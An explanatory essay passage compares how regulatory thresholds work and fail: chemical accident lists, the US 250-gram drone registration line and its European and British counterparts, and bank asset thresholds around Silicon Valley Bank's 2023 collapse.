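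Even a modest extension could lead to a lawsuit. EPA put high explosives on its list in 1994, and the manufacturers' trade association sued. EPA removed them in 1998 under a settlement in which the association promised to help local emergency services prepare.

Chemical and oil companies also opposed a wider OSHA rule, and in 1996 their trade associations told the agency that it would cost a great deal, particularly for small businesses, and bring little benefit. Their case is strongest against criteria that require expert judgment. In one option the Board described, each company would assess its own processes and be covered by the rule if it found that a catastrophe was possible. That would catch dangerous combinations that no list includes, but it would give companies a reason to find their processes safe, much as researchers have a reason to answer "no" under the pathogen policies. OSHA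 would also need enough experts to check the assessments.

A numerical criterion avoids some of this. New Jersey proposed to regulate mixtures that release at least 100 calories per gram when they react, if a site held enough to cause a damaging blast 100 metres away. It adopted a version of this rule in 2003. The test still depends on the company knowing which chemicals might mix, so it could miss an accidental combination that nobody had considered. Seveso III instead counts dangerous substances that a site could foreseeably produce if it lost control of a process. The dioxin at Seveso formed this way, and its threshold is now one kilogram.

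Lists are also slow to change, because an American agency must usually complete a full rulemaking to add a chemical. OSHA's list did not reflect the National Fire Protection Association's 1991 and 1994 changes to its ratings. In December 2020 an explosion killed a worker at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia during the drying of a chemical that neither federal rule covered. Primatech, a safety consultancy, reports that the Board again named the fixed lists as a contributing cause.

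## Drones and the 250-gram registration line

Drone registration in the United States uses one weight threshold for all hobbyist drones, whereas the chemical accident rules set a separate threshold for each substance. Owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and lighter ones only if someone flies them for work. The group that proposed the threshold published its arithmetic, so it is easy to examine.

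The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed that group, the Registration Task Force, in October 2015. Federal law already required owners to register all aircraft, including drones, but the FAA had not enforced this requirement against hobbyists. The task force's 25 members included the drone makers DJI and Parrot, retailers such as Walmart, and associations of airline pilots and model-aircraft flyers. According to its *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the group met for three days and wanted registration to teach owners the safety rules and let investigators trace a drone to its owner.

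### How the task force reached 250 grams

The members of the FAA's 2015 registration task force considered speed, altitude, cameras and flight time before choosing weight, which owners could easily understand. They calculated only the danger to people on the ground and left out collisions with aircraft because they had no data on them, although airspace safety was one of the main reasons for the register.

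The calculation had three steps:

1. The task force took a lethality figure from a 2012 report by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. An object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head.
2. It worked out how fast a broken drone falls. The drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, so *mg* = ½*ρSCV*², where *m* is mass, *g* is gravity, *ρ* is the density of air, *S* is the drone's area, *C* is its drag coefficient and *V* is its final speed. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres (10 by 20 centimetres) and a drag coefficient of 0.3.
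3. It looked for the mass at which the falling drone would carry 80 joules. Kinetic energy is ½*mV*², which at that final speed equals *m*²*g* ÷ (*ρSC*). Setting this to 80 gives about 245 grams, which the task force rounded to 250.

As a check, a 250-gram object moving at 25 metres per second has ½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules.

The area and the drag coefficient were assumptions. A drag coefficient of 0.3 is typical of a streamlined car, and a tumbling drone with four arms probably meets more resistance. Doubling the coefficient would raise the threshold to about 350 grams, while halving the drone's area would lower it to about 170. The lethality figure came from British research on debris from accidental explosions, and a plastic drone that bends or breaks on impact may do less harm than a rigid fragment with the same energy.

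The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill somebody:

deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × drone's area × people per square metre × share of people outdoors × chance that a hit kills

= 1/100 × 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 5 deaths in 100 million flight hours. The inputs are multiplied, so an error in any one changes the result in proportion. The last column of the table varies one input at a time.

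| Input | Task force's value | Basis | If it were instead | Deaths per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 100 hours | Assumption | 10 hours | 47 |
| People per square mile | 10,000 | Assumption, for a dense city | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Area | 0.02 m² | Assumed size of the drone | 0.1 m² | 23 |
| Share of people outdoors | 20% | Assumption | 5% | 1.2 |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30% | Research on explosion debris | 3% | 0.5 |

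The clearest mistake is probably the area. The formula uses only the drone's own area, which treats each person as a point on the ground and leaves out deaths caused when the drone's edge hits the side of somebody's head. For a head about 20 centimetres across, the area in which the drone's centre could land and still hit is about 0.1 square metres, which makes the risk five times higher. But the task force also made assumptions that raise the estimate. It assumed every hit would be on the head, and it used the population density of a city even though the FAA did not allow flights over bystanders.

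The task force used this second calculation only to test whether the risk at 250 grams was tolerable, not to derive the figure. The answer depended on which type of aviation was used for comparison. The task force put the acceptable risk for commercial air transport at about 1 in a billion and the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at about 5 in 100,000. Its estimate for 250-gram drones fell between the two, a level it called reasonably acceptable.

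Some members asked why drones should ever have to be safer than general aviation. By that benchmark, the formula gives little reason to register any consumer drone. Even a drone that had five times the area and killed everybody it hit would be about 60 times safer than general aviation. The best reply is that most people in private planes have chosen the risk, unlike pedestrians under a drone.

Members also disagreed about the result. Some thought 250 grams was so low that it would cover toys and make owners take the register less seriously, and they pointed out that other countries were using or considering 1 or 2 kilograms. Others wanted no exemption at all. Several members cited 25 years of FAA records in which small and medium birds, averaging four pounds (1.8 kg), had very rarely caused fatal accidents. The comparison with birds became weaker in 2017, when a study of airborne collisions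 by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, found that a drone does more damage to an aircraft than a bird of the same weight because the drone's motors and battery are hard.

All the members agreed that the FAA should not reuse the 250-gram limit to restrict flights or create categories unless safety required it. The FAA has since reused it in its rules for flights over people. Since 2021, a drone of up to 250 grams with no exposed blades can qualify for these flights without impact tests. Drones that need registration must also broadcast their identity and position (Remote ID), so 250 grams also became the Remote ID threshold for hobbyists.

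### Taylor v. Huerta

The FAA adopted the 250-gram line in December 2015. It charged $5 for registration, which the task force had wanted to be free. Owners who failed to register faced up to three years in prison, according to the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. The task force had asked for a milder scale of penalties, noting that the existing ones were meant for drug traffickers and tax evaders who hid their aircraft.

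John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued the FAA over the registration rule. In 2012 Congress had barred the agency from making any rule "regarding a model aircraft", a term that covered drones flown for fun. The FAA argued that it was only starting to enforce the old duty to register aircraft. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument and struck down the rule for hobbyists. The judges took no view on whether registration was a good idea, and in a passage quoted by Courthouse News they left it to Congress to decide whether to repeal its ban.

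Congress restored the registration rule on December 12, 2017, in a clause of the annual defence act (reproduced by Rupprecht Law, a drone law practice). The same court acknowledged the change in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2018). Congress repealed the 2012 ban itself in October 2018.

The seven-month gap arose because the FAA based its trigger on a physical property, but Congress had already excluded most of the drones it covered because of their owners' purpose. The choice of weight did not cause the gap. Purpose still affects who must register. A hobbyist can fly a 249-gram drone without registering it, but a photographer who uses the same drone for paid work must register.

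### What the records can and cannot measure

By March 2017 the FAA had counted more than 770,000 registrations. Nearly all of those owners were presumably false positives, because their drones would never hurt anyone. But each paid only $5, or about $3.9 million in total. US transport officials then valued preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so preventing a single death would have justified the fees, though not necessarily the owners' time. Whether registration has prevented any deaths is unknown.

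The register is also a poor measure of compliance. One hobbyist registration covers all of a person's drones, and the FAA cannot require shops to register buyers because its authority covers flying rather than sales. The FAA therefore lacks a reliable count of the people who should have registered. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) reports that the European Union had more than two million registered operators by the end of 2024, about 20% more than a year earlier. It also warns of a growing number of unregistered drones but does not estimate how many there are.

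Evidence on injuries suggests that 250 grams was a cautious threshold for falling drones. In its 2017 study of ground collisions, ASSURE dropped drones and other objects on crash-test dummies. A DJI Phantom 3, which weighs about 1.2 kilograms, was far less likely to injure a head than a block of wood or steel of the same weight, because the drone absorbed much of the energy. Propellers are also dangerous, and even a light drone can have sharp blades. In 2015 a toddler in Worcestershire, England, lost an eye to a drone's propeller.

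Confirmed collisions between drones and aircraft are too rare to show much about which weights are dangerous. In September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 weighing about 1.4 kilograms hit an Army helicopter near New York and dented a rotor blade. Hobbyists did not have to register their drones at the time. Investigators used a serial number on a piece of the drone to find the pilot through the manufacturer's records.

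In January 2025 a drone hit a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. Press reports identified the drone as one of DJI's Mini models, which weigh less than 250 grams with the standard battery. If so, the registration rule would have exempted a drone that could damage a plane. A lower line might not have prevented the collision, since the pilot broke rules that apply at any weight by flying the drone out of sight and into closed airspace.

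Pilots' sighting reports are far more numerous, with the FAA receiving more than 100 a month, but they are weak evidence. A pilot usually sees the object for only a second or two, cannot weigh it and may mistake a bird or balloon for a drone. GAO noted in 2018 that the FAA could rarely verify the reports. Analysts also classify them differently. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobbyists' association on the task force, found in 2015 that only 27 of 764 reports explicitly described a near miss. Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone used broader criteria, including an estimated distance of less than 500 feet, and classed about a third of 921 incidents as close encounters.

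Drone sightings can still influence policy. Reports of drones closed several European airports in late 2025, including Munich's twice in two days, and added to the pressure for stricter rules. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, argues that many of the supposed drones were planes or stars.

### The duty to report accidents

US rules for commercial drone pilots also include an incident-based trigger. Under section 107.9 of the FAA's rules, the pilot must report an accident within 10 days if it causes a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The FAA first proposed requiring a report of any injury or property damage, but narrowed the requirement before the rule took effect in 2016.

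Under the narrower duty, pilots do not have to report scratches, but they also do not have to report the events that would help test the 250-gram line. A drone that loses power and falls into an empty field causes no reportable damage, so the FAA cannot use these reports to check the assumption of one failure per 100 flight hours. Pilots do not have to report near misses either. The section does not apply to people flying under the separate rules for hobbyists, who are the people most affected by the weight threshold.

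Commercial pilots must also assess their own accidents. A pilot who chips a car's paint has to estimate whether the repair will cost $400 or $600, and has some reason to prefer the lower figure. A serious injury is harder to hide, because the victim or a hospital may contact the authorities.

### Drones built to weigh 249 grams

In 2019 DJI, which had sat on the task force, released the 249-gram Mavic Mini. Japan's threshold was then 200 grams, and DroneXL reports that DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery. A company representative confirmed that DJI made this version to get under the limit. Japan later lowered its threshold to 100 grams, so the lighter battery no longer exempted the drone.

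This is deliberate bunching, and whether it counts as evasion depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent. It probably made people on the ground safer. DJI's Spark, released in 2017, weighed about 300 grams. By the task force's formula, it would hit the ground with 120 joules, compared with 83 for a 249-gram drone with the same area and drag. By contrast, a bank that stops growing just below an asset threshold may be as risky as before. The safety gain from lighter drones could shrink if exemption from registration leads people to buy more drones and fly them more often.

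The benefit is much smaller for aircraft and secure sites. A 249-gram drone can carry a good camera, fly several kilometres and reach the height of a landing plane. As the technology improved, manufacturers put more capability into the same weight, and the FAA had no owner's name for many of those drones. Owners can also exceed the limit without noticing, because it covers everything on board. A larger battery or propeller guards can take a Mini above 250 grams.

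### Energy and cameras in Europe

The EU's main registration threshold is also 250 grams. The operator of a lighter drone must still register if the drone could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy, or if it has a camera or other sensor that can capture personal data and is not legally a toy.

The EU's energy test covers fast racing drones that a weight limit alone would miss. A 200-gram drone passes 80 joules of impact energy at about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres an hour. The camera test deals with privacy, which has little to do with weight. Together, the two tests make the EU's trigger fit its purposes better than the American one. The EU's trigger is harder for owners to check, though, because they can weigh a drone on a kitchen scale but cannot measure its impact energy at home.

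The EU also sorts new drones into classes. C0 covers drones under 250 grams. C1 covers drones under 900 grams, as well as heavier ones that would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head if they hit it at terminal velocity. The energy test gives manufacturers a reason to build drones that bend or crumple, whereas a weight limit alone only encourages them to make drones lighter.

### Britain's 100-gram line

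The UK inherited the EU's system, then lowered its main threshold to 100 grams on January 1, 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, explained the change in its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025). The CAA said the exemption for toys had confused owners and police because the definition was vague. It also said that many drones under 250 grams had become "highly capable", and that only 21% of drone users in a survey could name the 400-foot height limit without a prompt.

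Pilots of drones weighing 100 grams or more must now pass a free online test. If a drone in that range has a camera, somebody must also register as its operator. The CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimated that the change could affect up to 500,000 people.

The table compares the duties of somebody flying outdoors for fun in late 2026.

| Drone | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
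|---|---|---|---|
| 90 g, with camera | No registration | Registration, unless it is a toy | No test or registration |
| 200 g, no camera | No registration | Registration only if it can exceed 80 joules | Test |
| 249 g, with camera | No registration | Registration, unless it is a toy | Test and registration |
| 300 g, with camera | Registration | Registration | Test and registration |

The British change also ended the registration requirement for some operators. Before 2026, anyone operating a 90-gram camera drone had to register unless the drone was a toy. The CAA accepted this loss of coverage in exchange for a threshold that owners and police could check by weighing the drone.

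About 70% of respondents to the CAA's consultation who had a view opposed the test for drones under 250 grams, mainly because they thought the risk was too low to justify it. But model-aircraft flyers sent 77% of the online responses. Among everyone else, support for the test and a new minimum weight averaged 46%.

The CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document*, which made its case to ministers, offers no calculation like the task force's and says only that the lightest drones can create little risk. By the task force's formula, a 100-gram drone of the same size would land with about 13 joules, far below 80, so the danger of a falling drone cannot explain the new line. The argument about capability and the survey result explain it better, although ignorance of the height limit would justify a test at any weight. The United States requires a test for all recreational flyers, including those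 with drones under 250 grams.

The European Commission now wants to extend registration and identification to all drones above 100 grams, for security reasons. Under a draft that the EU's aviation safety agency discussed with industry in June 2026, a drone with Remote ID would not take off until its owner had entered a valid registration number. The first changes could apply from mid-2028.

DroneXL objects that a hostile operator will never register, so the rule would mainly produce a list of law-abiding hobbyists. This is a fair criticism of registration as a defence against sabotage. The criticism applies less to careless owners, who probably cause many of the ordinary incidents and would find it hard to fly a shop-bought drone without registering. People who build or modify their own drones could still avoid the lock. A list of legitimate operators could also help police decide which drones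 to investigate first.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The next US threshold is whether the pilot can see the drone. Current rules normally require the pilot to keep it in sight, so a company that wants to inspect a long pipeline or deliver parcels needs a waiver or exemption. A proposed set of rules called Part 108 would let qualified operators make such flights without case-by-case waivers, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

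The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. It missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House budget office began reviewing the final text on July 10 and had not finished by December 3, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress.

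The most disputed provision would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A small drone can be very hard to see from a cockpit, so these pilots might not know that one was there. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

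## Asset thresholds for banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US banking law sets many of its thresholds in total assets, which are mainly a bank's loans and the securities it owns. A bank's assets can double within a year, whereas a drone's weight hardly changes after it leaves the factory. Assets are a proxy for how much damage a bank's failure would do to the rest of the financial system, but a much weaker guide to how likely the bank is to fail.

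### From one threshold to four categories

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to write "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards included:

- capital rules, which make shareholders put up enough money to absorb losses
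- liquidity rules, which make the company hold cash and easily sold assets in case depositors want their money back
- stress tests, which estimate how much the company would lose in an imagined recession
- plans for winding up the company if it fails.

Some lighter duties begin at $10 billion in assets. The best known is the Durbin Amendment's limit on the fees a bank earns when its customers pay by debit card.

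In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, but gave the Fed discretion to apply the standards to companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed used that discretion in its 2019 "tailoring rule", which sorts large companies into four categories, with the strictest rules for Category I.

| Category | US companies it covers |
|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks, the largest and most interconnected |
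| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other companies with at least $100 billion in assets |

The alternative tests in Categories II and III cover some companies whose business is riskier than their size suggests, but only if they have at least $100 billion in assets. None of the tests measures how fast a company is growing or how much it relies on deposits above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and Silicon Valley Bank was extreme in both respects.

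### How averaging delays the rules

A company enters Category IV when its average assets over four quarters reach $100 billion. Averaging stops companies from moving in and out of a category because of one unusual quarter, but it also delays a growing bank's entry. The table shows two invented banks, one adding $2 billion a quarter and the other $20 billion.

| Quarter | Slow bank's assets | Four-quarter average | Fast bank's assets | Four-quarter average |
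|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $97 billion | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| 2 | $102 billion | $99 billion | $120 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | $104 billion | $101 billion | $140 billion | $110 billion |

Both banks come under the rules two quarters after reaching $100 billion. By then the slower-growing bank is 4% over the threshold and the faster-growing one is 40% over. The delay matters far more for the faster-growing bank, because its managers and supervisors have had less time to adapt.

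Transition periods then add to the delay. A company that crosses the threshold by September 30 comes under the Fed's stress-test rules on January 1 of the second year after that. The Fed tests Category IV companies only in even-numbered years. A company that crossed in June 2021 would therefore have come under the rules in January 2023 and taken its first test in 2024.

### Silicon Valley Bank's growth

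Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life sciences companies, many of them start-ups backed by venture capital. When investors put large sums into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the bank's start-up customers deposited the money there. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, reports that assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, the bank's parent grew by 271% and the banking industry by 29%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

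The bank had almost come under the stricter rules years earlier. At the end of 2017 it had about $50 billion in assets, and its managers were discussing the move to those rules with their examiners. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that after the 2018 law the bank stayed under regional supervision and its managers made no plan to prepare for the stricter rules.

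The table combines dates from the inspector general's report and the Fed's review. It treats the bank and its parent as one, since the bank held more than 98% of the parent's assets.

| Date | The bank's position | What applied |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | About $50 billion in assets | Regional supervision, with a yearly stress test run by the bank itself |
| 2018 | Congress and the Fed raise the thresholds | The duty to run its own stress test ends |
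| End of 2020 | $113 billion | Regional supervision |
| February 2021 | Moves to the Fed's large-bank programme | A new supervisory team starts to form in March |
| June 2021 | Average assets pass $100 billion | Category IV, with most duties delayed |
| January 2022 | About $211 billion | Monthly liquidity reports and a yearly capital plan |
| July 2022 | Customers are withdrawing more than they deposit | Liquidity risk rules, with quarterly internal stress tests |
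| March 2023 | The bank fails | No Fed stress test yet |

Under the pre-2018 rules, the Fed would have first stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank in 2020 and repeated the test every year. The higher threshold and the transition period delayed the first test to 2024, a year after the bank failed.

### The run of March 2023

The bank put much of its new money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the securities' market value falls when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. Rates rose sharply in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank carry most of these securities at roughly what it had paid, as long as it intended to keep them until they matured. By the end of the year, the unrealized loss on the securities carried this way was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity.

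A bank can survive such losses if its depositors stay. But about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Many depositors knew one another or shared the same investors, and alarm spread quickly through social media.

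Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, together about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of March 10. By May, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

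The government then protected all of the bank's depositors, including uninsured ones, because it judged that their losses would threaten the wider financial system. It did the same for Signature Bank, which failed two days later with about $110 billion in assets. Congress had decided in 2018 that banks of this size did not automatically need the enhanced standards. Signature also had no holding company, so most of the standards would not have applied to it at any size.

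### The liquidity shortfall under the earlier rules

The Fed's review compared the bank with the rules in force before 2019. The main liquidity rule was the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = cash and easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflow expected over 30 days of stress

The ratio had to be at least 100%. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank's ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion, and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. It would have been below 100% throughout the 12 months before the failure, with a low of 73% in September 2022, so under the old rule supervisors would have had a warning about a year before the run.

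Under this estimate, the bank's foreign exposure would have brought it under the full ratio, although the estimate is often taken as proof that Congress should have kept the $50 billion threshold. Before 2019, the ratio applied in full to companies with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank passed $10 billion in foreign exposure in 2020. The review acknowledges that the bank might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid the rule.

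Category IV companies with a lot of short-term wholesale funding must meet a reduced version of the ratio, set at 70%. The bank was due to become subject to this requirement in late 2023. The Fed calculated that the bank would have passed the reduced test in every month before its failure, so applying the 2019 rules without a delay would not have exposed this weakness.

An extra $14 billion would also have covered only about a tenth of the roughly $140 billion that customers withdrew or tried to withdraw. The stronger argument for the old ratio is that the bank would have had to publish it every quarter and correct any shortfall, perhaps by holding more cash and fewer long-term bonds. The review says only that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

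The old capital rules would have made less difference. The bank would have had to subtract $1.9 billion of losses on the securities it was prepared to sell, which would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the 7% minimum, including a buffer. Neither version of the rules counted the much larger losses on securities it meant to keep.

### Whether the threshold was the main failure

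Many people blame the bank's managers and supervisors more than the threshold. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (problems that examiners had told it to fix), about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

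Supervisors were slow to enforce even a rule that already applied. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and its managers responded in part by switching to less cautious assumptions. The shortfall violated the Fed's liquidity regulation, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of it as an "operational" matter.

An earlier Fed stress test might not have helped much either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the harshest scenario in the 2022 tests assumed falling interest rates on government debt. Falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds, so the test would have shown a gain on the holdings that were actually losing money. The older rules also required a bank to run its own tests, with scenarios suited to its risks. Those might have included a rise in rates,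 but Silicon Valley Bank's managers had a habit of changing assumptions that gave unwelcome results.

In *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform when it should have blamed inflation and its own rate rises. The rate rises did cause the losses, but many other banks faced the same rises and survived, and one purpose of supervision is to find the banks that would not survive them.

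The threshold also determined how closely supervisors looked at Silicon Valley Bank, though the opposing reading tends to treat supervision as a separate matter. In July 2018 the Fed raised its own threshold for intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer attention to the bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20 once it moved to the large-bank programme.

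The threshold was meant to set a minimum level of attention, and supervisors could have started earlier, but senior Fed officials worried that doing so would "pull forward" the enhanced standards before the bank reached the threshold. The Federal Reserve reports that its staff described the resulting jump as a "cliff effect".

The dates of the findings offer some support for this view. Examiners opened 24 of the 31 findings after the bank entered Category IV, including all six on liquidity. The count overstates the change, because the bank had more time to resolve older findings and many of the 24 concerned computer systems. Still, an experienced team would probably have found the liquidity problems sooner if it had arrived in 2018.

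The threshold was therefore probably one cause among several, and mattered mostly through its effect on supervision. Consistent with this, the inspector general recommended that the Fed consider adjusting regional supervision for rapid growth and unusual business models, and that it involve large-bank supervisors before a bank crosses the threshold.

### Banks that stop below a threshold or jump over it

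A bank approaching a threshold can slow its growth to stay below it. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks slightly below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets to other banks, before and after 2010. They found that the banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly once the Act applied.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used bunching to estimate the cost of Dodd-Frank's rules, much as Garicano and colleagues did for French labour law. In their model, a bank stays below a threshold if the profit it gives up by not growing is smaller than the cost of complying, so more banks just under the threshold implies a higher cost. They concluded that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates.

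That result helps check the industry's figures. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. For a bank that earns 1% on $100 billion in assets, $50 million would be 5% of annual profit. An expense of that size is enough to make managers delay crossing the threshold, but not to stop a bank with good growth prospects.

Other banks try to cross a threshold by a wide margin so that they can spread the cost of compliance over a bigger business. At a congressional hearing reported by the ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's magazine, Representative Andy Barr argued that the $10 billion triggers push growing banks to expand rapidly to make up for lost card fees. If so, the threshold makes some banks safer by keeping them small but makes others riskier by speeding up their growth.

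New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years before the 2018 law. It later bought Flagstar Bank and, in March 2023, much of the failed Signature Bank, which took it past $100 billion. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70%, partly to build up capital for the Category IV rules, and its share price fell by more than a third in a day. The threshold was not its only problem, because it also had to set aside money for bad property loans.

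Evidence that thresholds prevent mergers is weaker. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, according to S&P figures that Reuters published in September 2026. This figure doesn't show how many mergers there would have been without the thresholds. High interest rates, falling share prices and slow approvals also discourage deals.

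### Designating companies one at a time

Dodd-Frank has a different process for insurers, lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, which can place such a company under the Fed's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The decision requires the votes of two-thirds of the council's members, including the chair.

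The council still used a size threshold to decide where to look. Under its 2012 guidance, it screened companies in three stages:

1. It picked out companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other tests, such as $20 billion of debt or assets more than 15 times their equity.
2. It examined those companies using public information and data that regulators already had.
3. It asked the remaining companies for more information, then decided whether to propose a designation. A company could ask for a hearing before the final vote.

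Crossing the threshold only triggered an inquiry, and the council had to justify any controls. The council designated four companies: the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial in September 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation for three main reasons. The council had assumed that MetLife was in distress, despite promising in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. It had not properly estimated the losses that such distress would cause, and it had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018.

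The council removed the other three designations itself. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had cut its assets by more than half and become less reliant on short-term borrowing. AIG followed in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, leaving no designated companies.

GE Capital's escape shows what case-by-case designation can achieve. A bank can avoid a size threshold by selling a few billion dollars of safe assets, but GE Capital had to persuade the council that it had become less dangerous. However, each designation takes a great deal of work and can fail in court. The judge's first objection is especially hard for an agency worried about tail risks to answer, because the likelihood that a large, currently healthy insurer will collapse is very small and very hard to estimate.

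In 2019 the council made designation harder by committing to try first to deal with risky activities across a whole industry, and to designate a company only after weighing the costs and benefits and the company's likelihood of distress. The council removed those conditions in new guidance in November 2023, so it could again turn to designation first. It had not designated any company under the new guidance when the administration changed in January 2025. Both versions of the guidance rested on the same law, so the reach of this trigger depends heavily on who sits on the council.

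### Proposals to raise and index the thresholds

A fixed dollar threshold gets stricter over time, as inflation and economic growth push more banks over it. In January 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested that regulators adjust thresholds in line with nominal GDP (the size of the economy in current prices), according to Banking Dive. Risk.net estimated that this would raise the thresholds by 42%, take five banks out of Category III, and leave Synchrony and Flagstar (formerly New York Community) below the large-bank threshold.

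The Fed has kept the 2019 thresholds for now. The Federal Reserve's (2026) March capital proposal still describes Categories III and IV as generally covering companies with $100 billion to just under $700 billion in assets. In September, Reuters reported that the Fed was considering raising the top threshold to nearly $1 trillion and the lowest to nearly $150 billion for some requirements, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). That change would give the banks closest to $700 billion, including U.S. Bank, Capital One and PNC, room to grow. In October, Berry (2026) confirmed in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

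On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was developing a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports Bowman's argument that fixed thresholds add to a bank's burden even when its relative size, complexity and risk stay the same. Some thresholds have not changed for four decades, and the $10,000 threshold for cash reports is even older.

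In June 2026 the FDIC also proposed to change which banks it treats as large when setting insurance fees. The threshold would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets and be adjusted for inflation every four years. FDIC staff expect this to move 76 banks from the large group to the small one, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that another FDIC proposal would require banks to submit plans for their own failure only if they have at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion.

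Indexing the threshold to inflation is sensible, since a bank that has grown only as fast as prices is no more dangerous than before. The case for indexing it to economic growth is weaker. A bank that keeps its share of a growing economy might do the same relative damage if it failed, but its failure would cost the insurance fund more in real terms. Indexing also preserves any mistake in the original threshold. Signature Bank, with $110 billion in assets, was large enough for the government to step in, but it would fall well below a $150 billion threshold.

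A higher threshold would also have given Silicon Valley Bank more time. If the bank grew steadily in 2021, it passed $150 billion around May, several months after it passed $100 billion, so the averaging and transition periods would have started later. Raising the thresholds doesn't shorten those periods or reduce the jump in duties at each threshold. Zywicki (2026), in *Bank asset thresholds are warping America's financial system*, argues that such "cliffs" distort banks' decisions and calls on Congress to reform them.

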